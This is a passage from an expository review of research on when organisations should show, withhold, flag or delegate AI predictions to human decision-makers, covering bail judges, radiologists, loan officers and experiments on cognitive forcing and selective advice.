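| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Harmless defendants rated high risk | Risky defendants rated low risk |
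|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |

The selective system showed advice on 37% of cases and did better than constant advice. Advice at random times did worse than constant advice, so the gain came from choosing the right cases rather than from giving less advice overall. The selective system's choices were right 74% of the time. A version with perfect timing scored 0.825, but this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing what each defendant went on to do.

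Whether this is an improvement for the courts depends on how they weigh the two kinds of error. About 30% of the defendants in the data broke the terms of their release. In a group of 1,000 defendants with the same rate, selective advice would lead to high-risk ratings for about 106 fewer people who keep the terms than constant advice would, but it would also miss about 29 more who break them.

People also followed advice more closely when they saw it less often. On average, they moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate under the selective system and 32% when they always saw it. The figure was 77% for advice shown at random times, so good timing can't explain most of the difference. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and start to discount it. If so, selective advice may help more when it is right and harm more when it is wrong, and an organisation can't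 assume that G and L will stay the same once it starts withholding.

Constant advice seems to have made people lose some of their own skill. The algorithm never assigned anyone a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People who never saw them chose zero 10.5% of the time, and those who received selective advice did so 11.0% of the time. In both groups, these zero estimates were more accurate than average.

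Noti and Chen's system applies one rule to everyone, but it shows less advice to people whose first estimates are good. Over the session, people matched or beat the algorithm more often and the system advised them less, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels. However, people's first estimates mostly moved closer to the algorithm's, and became only slightly better at predicting what the defendants actually did.

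This system doesn't consider whether a particular person will make good use of advice. Wolczynski and colleagues address that with a program called TeamRules, which learns from a person's past decisions and from which advice she has accepted. It gives its advice as if–then rules, so that she can see the reason for each recommendation. The program looks for the rules that minimise

Σᵢ [ p(aᵢ) · 1(yᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ) + α · 1(ŷᵢ ≠ hᵢ) ].

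In this sum, yᵢ is the right answer for case i, hᵢ is the person's own answer and ŷᵢ is the program's, which equals hᵢ if the program gives no advice. The probability that the person would accept contradictory advice is p(aᵢ), and each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term makes the program concentrate on cases where she is likely to listen. The second adds a penalty α each time the program contradicts her, because she then spends time and effort working out who is right. There is no penalty when α = 0, but when α = 1 the penalty is as large as the one for the error the advice might prevent, so the program should give no advice at all.

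Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules only on simulated people. On loan data, with α set to 0, a "rational" decision-maker, who accepted advice only where he was weak, had an error rate of 22.9% alone, 11.1% with TeamRules and 10.0% with a program that advised him on every case. An "irrational" decision-maker accepted advice only where he was already accurate. Advice on every case raised his error rate from 22.0% to 41.2%, while TeamRules gave him no advice and left it at 22.0%. A "neutral" decision-maker, who was sensible most of the time, had an error rate of 22.9% alone, 21.1% with TeamRules and 24.1% with advice on every case.

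So the more sensibly someone uses advice, the less there is to gain from rationing it. These results assume exact knowledge of which advice each person will accept, which no employer has. In later work, *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) argue that advice must be selective and tailored to each expert to help reliably.

### Does experience predict who benefits?

A hospital could assign AI assistance by seniority much more easily than by studying how each doctor responds to advice. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether seniority would be a good guide. They analysed the readings of 140 radiologists, who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, half the time with an AI's predictions. The 324 patient cases are probably the same ones that Sun and colleagues used.

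The radiologists gave each abnormality a probability from 0 to 100, and Yu and colleagues measured how far these estimates were from the average judgment of five chest specialists. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. With AI, some radiologists' errors fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3. Errors fell by an average of 0.47 points in the half who responded better and rose by an average of 0.36 in the other half. These differences were real, and a hospital that could predict them would have a reason to give the AI to only some radiologists.

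Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how much AI assistance helped radiologists according to whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest radiology or had used AI tools before. They also combined the three characteristics to forecast who would benefit, but the group with the better forecast improved by 0.07 points and the group with the worse forecast by 0.09. The margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Familiarity with AI may still matter when a system withholds predictions, since Jabbour and colleagues found that withholding had a negative influence on clinicians who were new to AI but not on those who had used it.

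Like experience, skill without AI did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from using it. Radiologists who performed better without AI generally still performed better when everyone had it.

When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, they found no significant relationship between the two. When they deliberately used the same unaided readings to measure both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit. This method is misleading because some radiologists do badly on a set of cases through bad luck and will probably do better next time with or without AI, so they look like weak radiologists whom the AI has helped. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by testing its doctors, giving AI to those with the lowest scores and testing them again.

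The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' judgment, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. This is a reason to withhold predictions that are likely to be badly wrong, rather than withhold AI help from particular ranks of staff, if the hospital can identify those predictions.

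All the participants were radiologists, so the study doesn't rule out that a medical student or a family doctor would gain more than a specialist. But it is evidence against using years of service to decide which radiologists get help. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist's response to the AI, under realistic conditions, before deciding whether to provide it.

Such testing may take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI cuts a doctor's error rate from 50% to 20%, a hospital would need about 40 of her decisions with AI and 40 without. Detecting a cut from 25% to 20% would take about 1,100 of each. The hospital might also have to start again whenever the supplier updates the model. Modiste could learn from 100 photographs because the differences between the forms of support were large. The effects that Yu and colleagues found among radiologists were much smaller.

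### Unequal access among colleagues

Even a policy that improves decisions can be hard on the people it singles out. A doctor who can't see an AI score that her colleague can see may take this as a judgment on her competence, and she may be right. If the AI also saves time, she will see fewer patients than he does, which could affect her pay or chances of promotion.

Bhatt and Sargeant acknowledge that resignation for certain members of an organisation may raise issues of "disparate treatment", which in American law means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. They suggest that nudges may be better in such cases. But one of their own examples raises this problem. They would let non-native English speakers use ChatGPT to write more clearly but prohibit them from using it for critical decisions. Access would depend on someone's first language, which is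 a poor measure of how well they write or decide and often indicates where they come from.

Bhatt and colleagues worry that employers could use personalised policies to block access in a "big brother" way, or to reserve the benefits of AI for a privileged few. Personalising a policy also requires a record of each person's mistakes, which an employer could use to monitor staff. Bhatt and colleagues expect that organisations will need explicit consent to use these records, and may have to justify their decision to anyone barred from the model.

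One reply is that hospitals already give staff different powers according to their competence. Trainee surgeons operate under supervision, and few find this insulting, because the standard for operating alone is public, relevant to surgery, and one they can expect to meet. Rules on access to AI could work the same way if they relied on tested performance and let people ask to be retested. Seniority would be a bad basis for such rules among radiologists because, on the evidence from Yu and colleagues, it would treat junior staff differently without improving anyone's decisions.

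Rules that determine assistance case by case are easier to defend. Noti and Chen's participants all worked under the same rule, and what they saw depended on the estimate they had just made. When Modiste withheld mathematics answers from people who were good at mathematics, losing access was more a recognition of their skill than an insult.

An organisation could also adapt the form of the help instead of barring anyone from it. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), an assistant that tailored its answers to the user's expertise moderately improved results on a timed certification exam, but the detailed examples and explanations were less useful to non-experts under time pressure. Bhatt and colleagues suggest hiding the prediction behind a button, where anyone who wants it can still see it. This would spare the second-year doctor the embarrassment of having less access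 than her colleagues, but it won't protect her from wrong advice if she presses the button every time.

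## The case for showing the prediction with a warning

An organisation uses selective friction when it puts its uncertain predictions behind a button or marks them with a warning. The argument for it is that an uncertain prediction still contains information, and a clinician who knows it is doubtful can decide how much weight to give it.

The value of a predicted 55% chance of a disease depends on how common the disease is. In the hospital data that Jabbour and colleagues used, 31% of patients have pneumonia, so a well-calibrated estimate of 55% means that a patient is about 1.8 times as likely as the average patient to have it. That might be reason enough to order another test. With an entropy threshold of 0.9, the system would hide this estimate. It would also hide an estimate of 35%, which is barely above average, and the clinician would see the same message for both patients.

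### From nudges to yellow flags

In a passage headed "Nudging over Resigning", Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) accept that withholding AI may sometimes be too strong a measure, and suggest discouraging its use instead. For example, a social media company's moderation tool might warn staff that its prediction about a post is highly uncertain and suggest that they review the post by hand. Bhatt and Sargeant claim that nudging prevents overreliance just as resigning does, but they also say in the same article that uncertain predictions would probably make people's decisions worse. Both claims can be true only if the warning prevents that harm, and they offer no evidence that it does.

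Both have since moved towards friction. In a September 2026 conference paper, Sargeant and colleagues call friction "legally preferable" to abstention, partly because abstention would send some groups through a separate decision process more often than others. In their version, a yellow flag marks uncertain predictions, and staff have learned in training what it means. They say it is uncertain whether friction also improves decisions.

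Another advantage of friction is that it leaves people in charge. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. When the AI let them select only one action, which was always the right one, they made better decisions but felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. The paper also cites a case study of loan officers who mainly entered data into an AI system and passed on its decisions. They began to manipulate the data to regain some control. These findings are a reason not to let a system take over the decision, but a weak argument against withholding predictions, since a clinician who can't see a COPD score is free to decide about COPD as she likes.

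A flag is the lightest form of friction, because the user can ignore it. An extra click makes her ask for the prediction, and a delay gives her time to form her own view. An organisation can also make her commit to an answer before she sees the model's, or require her to write down her reasons. Sargeant and colleagues think written reasons are probably the best safeguard against rubber-stamping, and they want people to give them whether they agree or disagree with a prediction. If only disagreement required an explanation, agreeing would be the quickest way to clear a backlog.

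### Four outcomes for a loan application

Sargeant and colleagues consider what might happen when a loan officer sees a flagged prediction. Their hypothetical model rates each applicant's risk of default as low or high.

| Scenario | Uncertain prediction | Officer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk | Agrees | Loan refused |
| 2 | Low risk | Overrides | Loan refused |
| 3 | Low risk | Agrees | Loan granted |
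| 4 | High risk | Overrides | Loan granted |

In Scenarios 1 and 3, the officer may have considered the application carefully or may have ignored the flag, and the bank can't tell which from the decision alone. If the officer ignored it, a refusal passes on any bias in the model, and an approval may leave the applicant with a debt she can't repay. Human judgment can help most in Scenario 4, where an applicant may look risky only because the model's training data contained few people like her. An officer who knows more about her circumstances could correct the mistake.

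Scenario 2 worries Sargeant and colleagues most, because the applicant would have received the loan if the officer had followed the model. The officer may have information that the model lacks, but he may also be prejudiced or distrust any flagged prediction. If officers override favourable predictions more often for some groups than for others, the flag harms the people it ought to protect.

Sargeant and colleagues doubt that overrides do much good in general. They cite evidence that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. But their source, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, is about judges' bail decisions, so it is weaker evidence about loan officers than they suggest.

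The officer's incentives are another reason to expect refusals. A default will appear on his record, but nobody will find out if an applicant he turned down would have repaid. He may therefore refuse flagged applicants whichever outcome the model predicts, even though the flag means only that the model is unsure.

Some of these refusals would be sensible. If a bank earns £10 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £50 on each default, it profits on average only if the chance of repayment is above 83%. The hypothetical model counts anyone above 50% as low risk, so an officer who refuses an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying is overriding the model but saving the bank money. The bank could move the model's cut-off to 83% and flag the predictions close to it, so that overrides would reflect real disagreement about the applicant.

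### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt their own quick judgments, a technique called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this technique to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

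Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. Three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Design | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
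| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Simple | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have benefited less from correct advice. These averages imply that, on the meals the AI got right, accuracy was about 40% without AI, 72% with the simple designs and 67% with forcing.

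Forcing therefore cut the loss from wrong advice from 41 points to 22, and the gain from right advice from 32 points to 27. The break-even point, L / (G + L), falls from 56% to 45%. If the AI were right about half of a group of doubtful meals, its suggestions would make people less accurate in a simple design but slightly more accurate with forcing. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the forcing applied to every suggestion, not just the doubtful ones. But it shows how friction could make a prediction worth showing when an organisation would otherwise do better to hide it.

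The confidence statement was the closest of the five designs to a warning, because it appeared only when the AI was uncertain. It did no better than the explanation alone.

People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that lets its staff choose their favourite design may end up with the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

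In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues, including Bhatt and Sargeant, tested an extra click with 100 people. Participants answered 60 questions in the same four subjects as the Modiste experiment, and could press a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model on a short quiz in a subject had to press a second button before seeing its answer. Beside that button was a reminder of how many questions out of ten they and the model would each get right.

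The friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. A teacher who wants students to think for themselves might call this a success, but it wouldn't help a firm that wants better answers.

The friction group also looked at fewer answers in biology, where nobody had scored high enough on the quiz to get the second button. Collins and colleagues suggest that the reminders in other subjects may have lowered people's opinion of the model in general. The reminders in this experiment depended on the user's expertise, but flags for uncertainty could have the same side effect. If flags on 200 doubtful cases make clinicians distrust the model's predictions on 800 confident ones, the hospital could easily lose more than it gains.

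### Showing the probability

A warning can include the model's probability, so people know how doubtful the prediction is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

An unreliable prediction can still be very useful. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while groups who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. An organisation that withheld these predictions because they were wrong 40% of the time would have more than halved its staff's accuracy. The group that also saw probabilities scored highest, but with 20 people in each group, its score was not significantly better than that of the group that saw only the answer.

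On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities were 47.0% accurate and people who saw only the AI's answer were 48.5% accurate. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers. People who saw them corrected 35.0% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% without probabilities, but accepted 55.0% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%.

A written explanation by the language model worked much better and raised accuracy to 72.5%, although similar explanations did not help on the puzzles. Even with the explanation, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. An explanation may help when the user can check each step of an argument, as in a logic question. It is less clear what the user could check in an explanation of why someone will default on a loan.

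### Warning compared with withholding

Researchers can compare the two policies directly only if one group sees doubtful predictions with a warning and another sees only the warning. The 259 clinicians in the survey by Jabbour and colleagues either worked without AI, saw every prediction, or had some predictions withheld, so the survey can't show whether a warning would have worked as well as withholding.

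Bondi, Koster and colleagues did make the comparison in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), with 198 people recruited online. The participants looked for animals in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, all of which a model had deferred to humans because its predictions were uncertain. Each person judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions.

| What people saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
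|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A note that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.4% |
| The note and the prediction | about 58.9% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report for pairs of conditions. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues believe that the note about deferral made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate. Showing them the prediction as well removed most of the benefit.

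The result favours withholding, but the choice of photographs made that outcome likely. Bondi and colleagues selected them so that the model was right on exactly half, and a yes-or-no prediction that is right half the time contains no information. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. Without the note, right predictions raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7, so the model would have to be right more than 63% of the time for showing its predictions to help. Showing them without the note would therefore still have lowered accuracy slightly across all the deferred photographs. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for every dataset, use of AI or level of expertise.

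A similar comparison in *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) found almost no difference. In the experiment, 289 people guessed from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers used each person's first 20 guesses, and a set of rules the person helped to write, to estimate how likely that person was to be right about each later case.

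One group always saw the AI's answer, along with the estimated chances that the AI and the person would each be right. They were 75.8% accurate. Another group saw the AI's answer only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right, and otherwise saw just an explanation of its reasoning. They were 75.4% accurate. Hiding the answer helped when the AI was wrong but hurt about as much when it was right.

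People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were 72.0% accurate, while people who worked alone were 72.1% accurate. A doctor who learns that the model is 60% sure still has to know whether she would do better herself. Few people seem to know this. In a small preliminary study, Ma and colleagues found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy.

The best results, at 76.7%, came from people who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer whenever they were more likely than the AI to be right. This was the only group that did significantly better than the group shown the AI's confidence. A hospital could use the same order for doubtful predictions, so that clinicians give an independent opinion and still see the prediction.

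### When warnings fail

People find it hard to disregard a prediction after seeing it, particularly on a difficult case. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own answer, and by 4.5 points when they were confident. People and the model also tended to be wrong about the same photographs. If this is true of other tasks, warnings will appear mostly on the cases where people have the least knowledge to check the prediction against.

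People can also overreact to a warning. Sargeant and colleagues worry that those who are short of time or training will take it as proof that the prediction is unreliable. But most of a well-calibrated model's uncertain answers to yes-or-no questions are still right, so reversing them all would usually lead to more mistakes than following them.

For the same reason, many flags will look like false alarms. In the invented 1,000 cases from earlier, the model would be right in 60% of the 200 uncertain cases that were flagged. If a cautious hospital flagged another 200 cases, on which the model was right 90% of the time, the share of flagged predictions that were right would rise to 75%. Clinicians who find that flagged predictions are usually right will learn to click past the flag. Sargeant and colleagues warn that a flag may become less effective depending on how often it appears.

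Attaching a warning to every prediction is the extreme case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores an offender's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The score could not be the only basis for the sentence, and every report had to carry five written warnings. One is that the tool is proprietary, so how it calculates the scores cannot be disclosed. Another is that some studies have raised the question of whether it rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.

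Sargeant and colleagues compare this to selective friction, because the judge keeps the prediction but learns about its limits. Drawing on a 2017 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, they doubt the warnings will make judges much more sceptical. Judges have little ability to evaluate a risk tool, and once they have seen a score, their judgment will shift towards it.

The *Loomis* warnings are also less useful than a yellow flag. They are the same for every offender, so a judge can't use them to distinguish a doubtful score from a reliable one. They also don't help her correct a score. If a Black offender has a score of 8 and the judge knows the tool may overrate minority offenders, she still can't tell whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. If she had written down a provisional sentence before opening the report, she could at least see how far the score had moved her.

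## The case for letting the algorithm decide

A judge who can't tell how far to correct a risk score may do better to follow it. The same reasoning supports an organisation letting the algorithm decide even when its prediction is uncertain, which is the opposite of resignation. A blurred X-ray is hard for a clinician as well as for a model, so the hospital can't tell from the model's uncertainty which of them would make more mistakes.

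In the invented 1,000 cases, the model alone is right on 120 (60%) of the 200 uncertain ones. If clinicians are right on 150 (75%) of those, the hospital should let the clinicians decide them. If clinicians are right on only 110 (55%), the hospital should keep the model's answers, even though the model is equally uncertain in both situations.

A calibrated model's likelier answer to a yes-or-no question is also right at least half the time on average. But a person who gives weight to the wrong things can do worse than chance, as some American bail judges seem to have done.

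### Judges who overrode an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, covers 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest score and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

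Comparing these judges with the algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, which is a matter of policy, not skill.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by relying on the court's more or less random assignment of cases among the judges on duty, which meant that all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released everyone below that score.

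To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

ΔM = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate).

A positive ΔM means that the judge picked the wrong people to release. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did so. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although the margin of error is wide, from about 41% to 97%. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The expected rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone.

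The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, counted only violent ones, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. This suggests that the results don't arise just because the judges cared more about violence than about missed court dates.

These results are good evidence against letting most of these judges override the algorithm, but they don't show how the judges would have done without it, because all of them had seen its recommendations. The recommendations clearly affected the judges, whose release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal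 cases. Angelova and colleagues do cite earlier research in which algorithms substantially outperformed bail judges working alone, but that comparison isn't limited to uncertain cases either.

Few of the bail cases would have counted as uncertain under the entropy threshold of 0.9. An average risk of 14.7% has an entropy of 0.60. The study's figures imply that about 29% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released missed court or were arrested again, a rate with an entropy of 0.87. The algorithm recommended detaining such defendants because the city had set a low tolerance for risk, even though most would have appeared in court and not been arrested again.

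### Dividing X-rays between radiologists and an AI

Radiology experiments can test this more directly, because the same doctors can work with and without a prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that supplied the data for Yu and colleagues' study of which radiologists benefit from AI. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Accuracy again means agreement with five chest specialists.

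The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it saw only the X-ray. Yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while giving them the patient's history reduced their error by 4%. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. So Bhatt and Sargeant's conjecture that uncertain predictions make decisions worse was right for these radiologists.

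On those uncertain cases, radiologists working alone also did better than the AI working alone. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. So the experiment supports letting the algorithm decide many cases, but only those it is sure about.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers describe this with odds, so that a probability of 40% becomes 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. The fitted rule is

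log(final odds) = b · log(AI's odds / base odds) + d · log(own odds),

where the base odds reflect how common the condition is. For someone who combines two independent opinions correctly, b and d are both 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the base rate, the rule treats the AI's figure as new evidence of disease and raises her estimate to 50%. But she has already seen the shadow that the AI's figure is based on, so a second opinion of 30% should probably lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that such double counting would push radiologists in the wrong direction on 22.5% of their assessments, and on those assessments seeing the AI's estimate did make them less accurate.

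The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray. For each level of the AI's probability, they chose whichever of the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist with AI had the lowest value of

m · V + C.

V is the expected loss from wrong decisions, m is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, and C is the cost of the reader's time, which is about $10 for a radiologist and nothing for the AI. A false alarm counted about half as much as a missed diagnosis, in line with the radiologists' own decisions.

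For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can be a sign of pneumonia, the AI should read almost every X-ray if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. The true cost is presumably much higher. As that cost rises, the share of cases involving a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should work without the AI. Compared with having unassisted radiologists read every X-ray, the most accurate division of cases would make fewer errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case.

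If radiologists combined the two sources of evidence correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so better training could change how cases should be assigned. The policy's gains, like CoDoC's results, are simulated from existing readings. In Europe, limits on solely automated decisions may also prevent an AI from diagnosing half of a hospital's patients by itself.

### Results across many experiments

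Like radiologists, people in other fields often gain little from a good AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

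This is a demanding standard, because a doctor can do better with AI than she would alone and still count as a failure if the AI alone would have done better still. The average also combines different results: adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI alone, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) gives a newer, larger estimate of the shortfall, −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. It describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear, finding the papers and extracting the results with little human involvement. The interval overlaps with the earlier one, so this isn't clear evidence that combinations have become worse. But a growing shortfall would make sense, since better models should outperform people on more tasks.

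In the first of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, which used more recent AI, 27 people solved visual puzzles and could change their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. The predictions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 language model, in one half of the session and from a specialised neural network in the other. The researchers told participants on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer to 49.8% afterwards. An explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. If the AI was right as often on these puzzles as the screen claimed, they would have done much better by copying every answer.

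In the larger puzzle experiment, where the AI was right 60% of the time, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had made some of the decisions. Their rule used the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people whose answers they used. This is encouraging for dividing the work, but the researchers tested the rule on answers they had already collected, and the probabilities came from the specialised network, not from Claude. The people had also seen the AI's prediction before they answered.

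On the logic questions, where ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, only the group that read its explanations beat the AI. But the researchers set the AI's accuracy through their choice of questions, so neither experiment fairly compares people with current models.

A better model will have fewer uncertain cases, but it may still be right on only 60% of them. Suppose the hospital upgrades its model, and 150 of the 200 uncertain cases become confident ones. The remaining 50 may be those with the least evidence for anyone to use. Clinicians who were 75% accurate on the original 200 might be only 55% accurate on these, which is worse than the model's 60%, and the hospital should then stop handing these cases to them.

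### Designing a model for the cases it will get

Dividing the work between a person and a model also changes what makes the model good. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI agent that a user can hand decisions to without reviewing the results. The user hands over a type of case if she expects the agent to do better on it than she would. The user and the agent each see only some of the facts, so neither can tell apart cases that differ only in what the other sees.

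One of their examples is an agent that books flights. In the invented version below, only the user knows whether a trip is for business, and only the agent knows whether fares are currently low. The four combinations are equally common, and the loss is the squared difference between the chosen price limit and the right one.

| Trip | Fares | Right limit | Most accurate agent alone | Best agent for this user |
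|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Low | £200 | £400 | £200 |
| Personal | High | £400 | £500 | £400 |
| Business | Low | £600 | £400 | £200 |
| Business | High | £600 | £500 | £400 |

The agent that is most accurate alone has to compromise between the two kinds of trip. The user always gets business trips right, and on personal trips she can choose £300 and be wrong by only £100, so she never uses this agent. The other agent does very badly on business trips, and its average loss over all four situations is twice as high. But she hands over only her personal trips, which it gets exactly right, so together they make no errors. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can be better by any margin than the agent that performs best alone.

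To find the best delegate, the designer has to choose which of the user's categories the agent should serve well. If the user can observe ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 categories and more than 10³⁰⁰ possible sets of them. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large example in a reasonable time. Efficient methods exist for special cases, such as when the user or the agent sees only a few facts.

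A designer could instead release an agent, see which cases users hand over, retrain it on those and repeat. This often worked well in simulations, although it can settle on a design that is not the best. In the flight example, the method could fail if the designer began with the most accurate agent, because users would hand over no trips to learn from.

In this theory the user decides when to hand over, whereas a hospital practising algorithmic resignation decides for its clinicians. But the lesson about design still applies. If radiologists will read the doubtful X-rays, the hospital should compare suppliers' models on the other X-rays, and the model with the highest overall accuracy may not be the best one to buy.

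### What people know and who knows it

One reply is that people often have information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's reading would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Some of the radiologists' advantage in information may be temporary. Privacy rules and practical difficulties make it hard to collect clinical histories for training, but an AI that could read the patient's notes would lose much of its disadvantage.

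In the bail study, the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They used the facts in the algorithm's scores much as their colleagues did, so their advantage probably came from other information. In a survey, they placed more importance than the less skilled judges on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after a different defendant, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

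These judges found extra information even though they had little opportunity to look for it. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. A clinician who can examine her patient has a better chance of learning something the model doesn't know.

A court that wanted to let only skilled judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more skilled judges, and that was the only significant difference. Past performance was a better guide. After allowing for chance, judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half. But with an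 average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rate most individuals reliably, so the court could be fairly sure that a few judges deserved to override the algorithm but not which ones.

Public pressure doesn't seem to solve the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. The judges soon went back to their usual practice.

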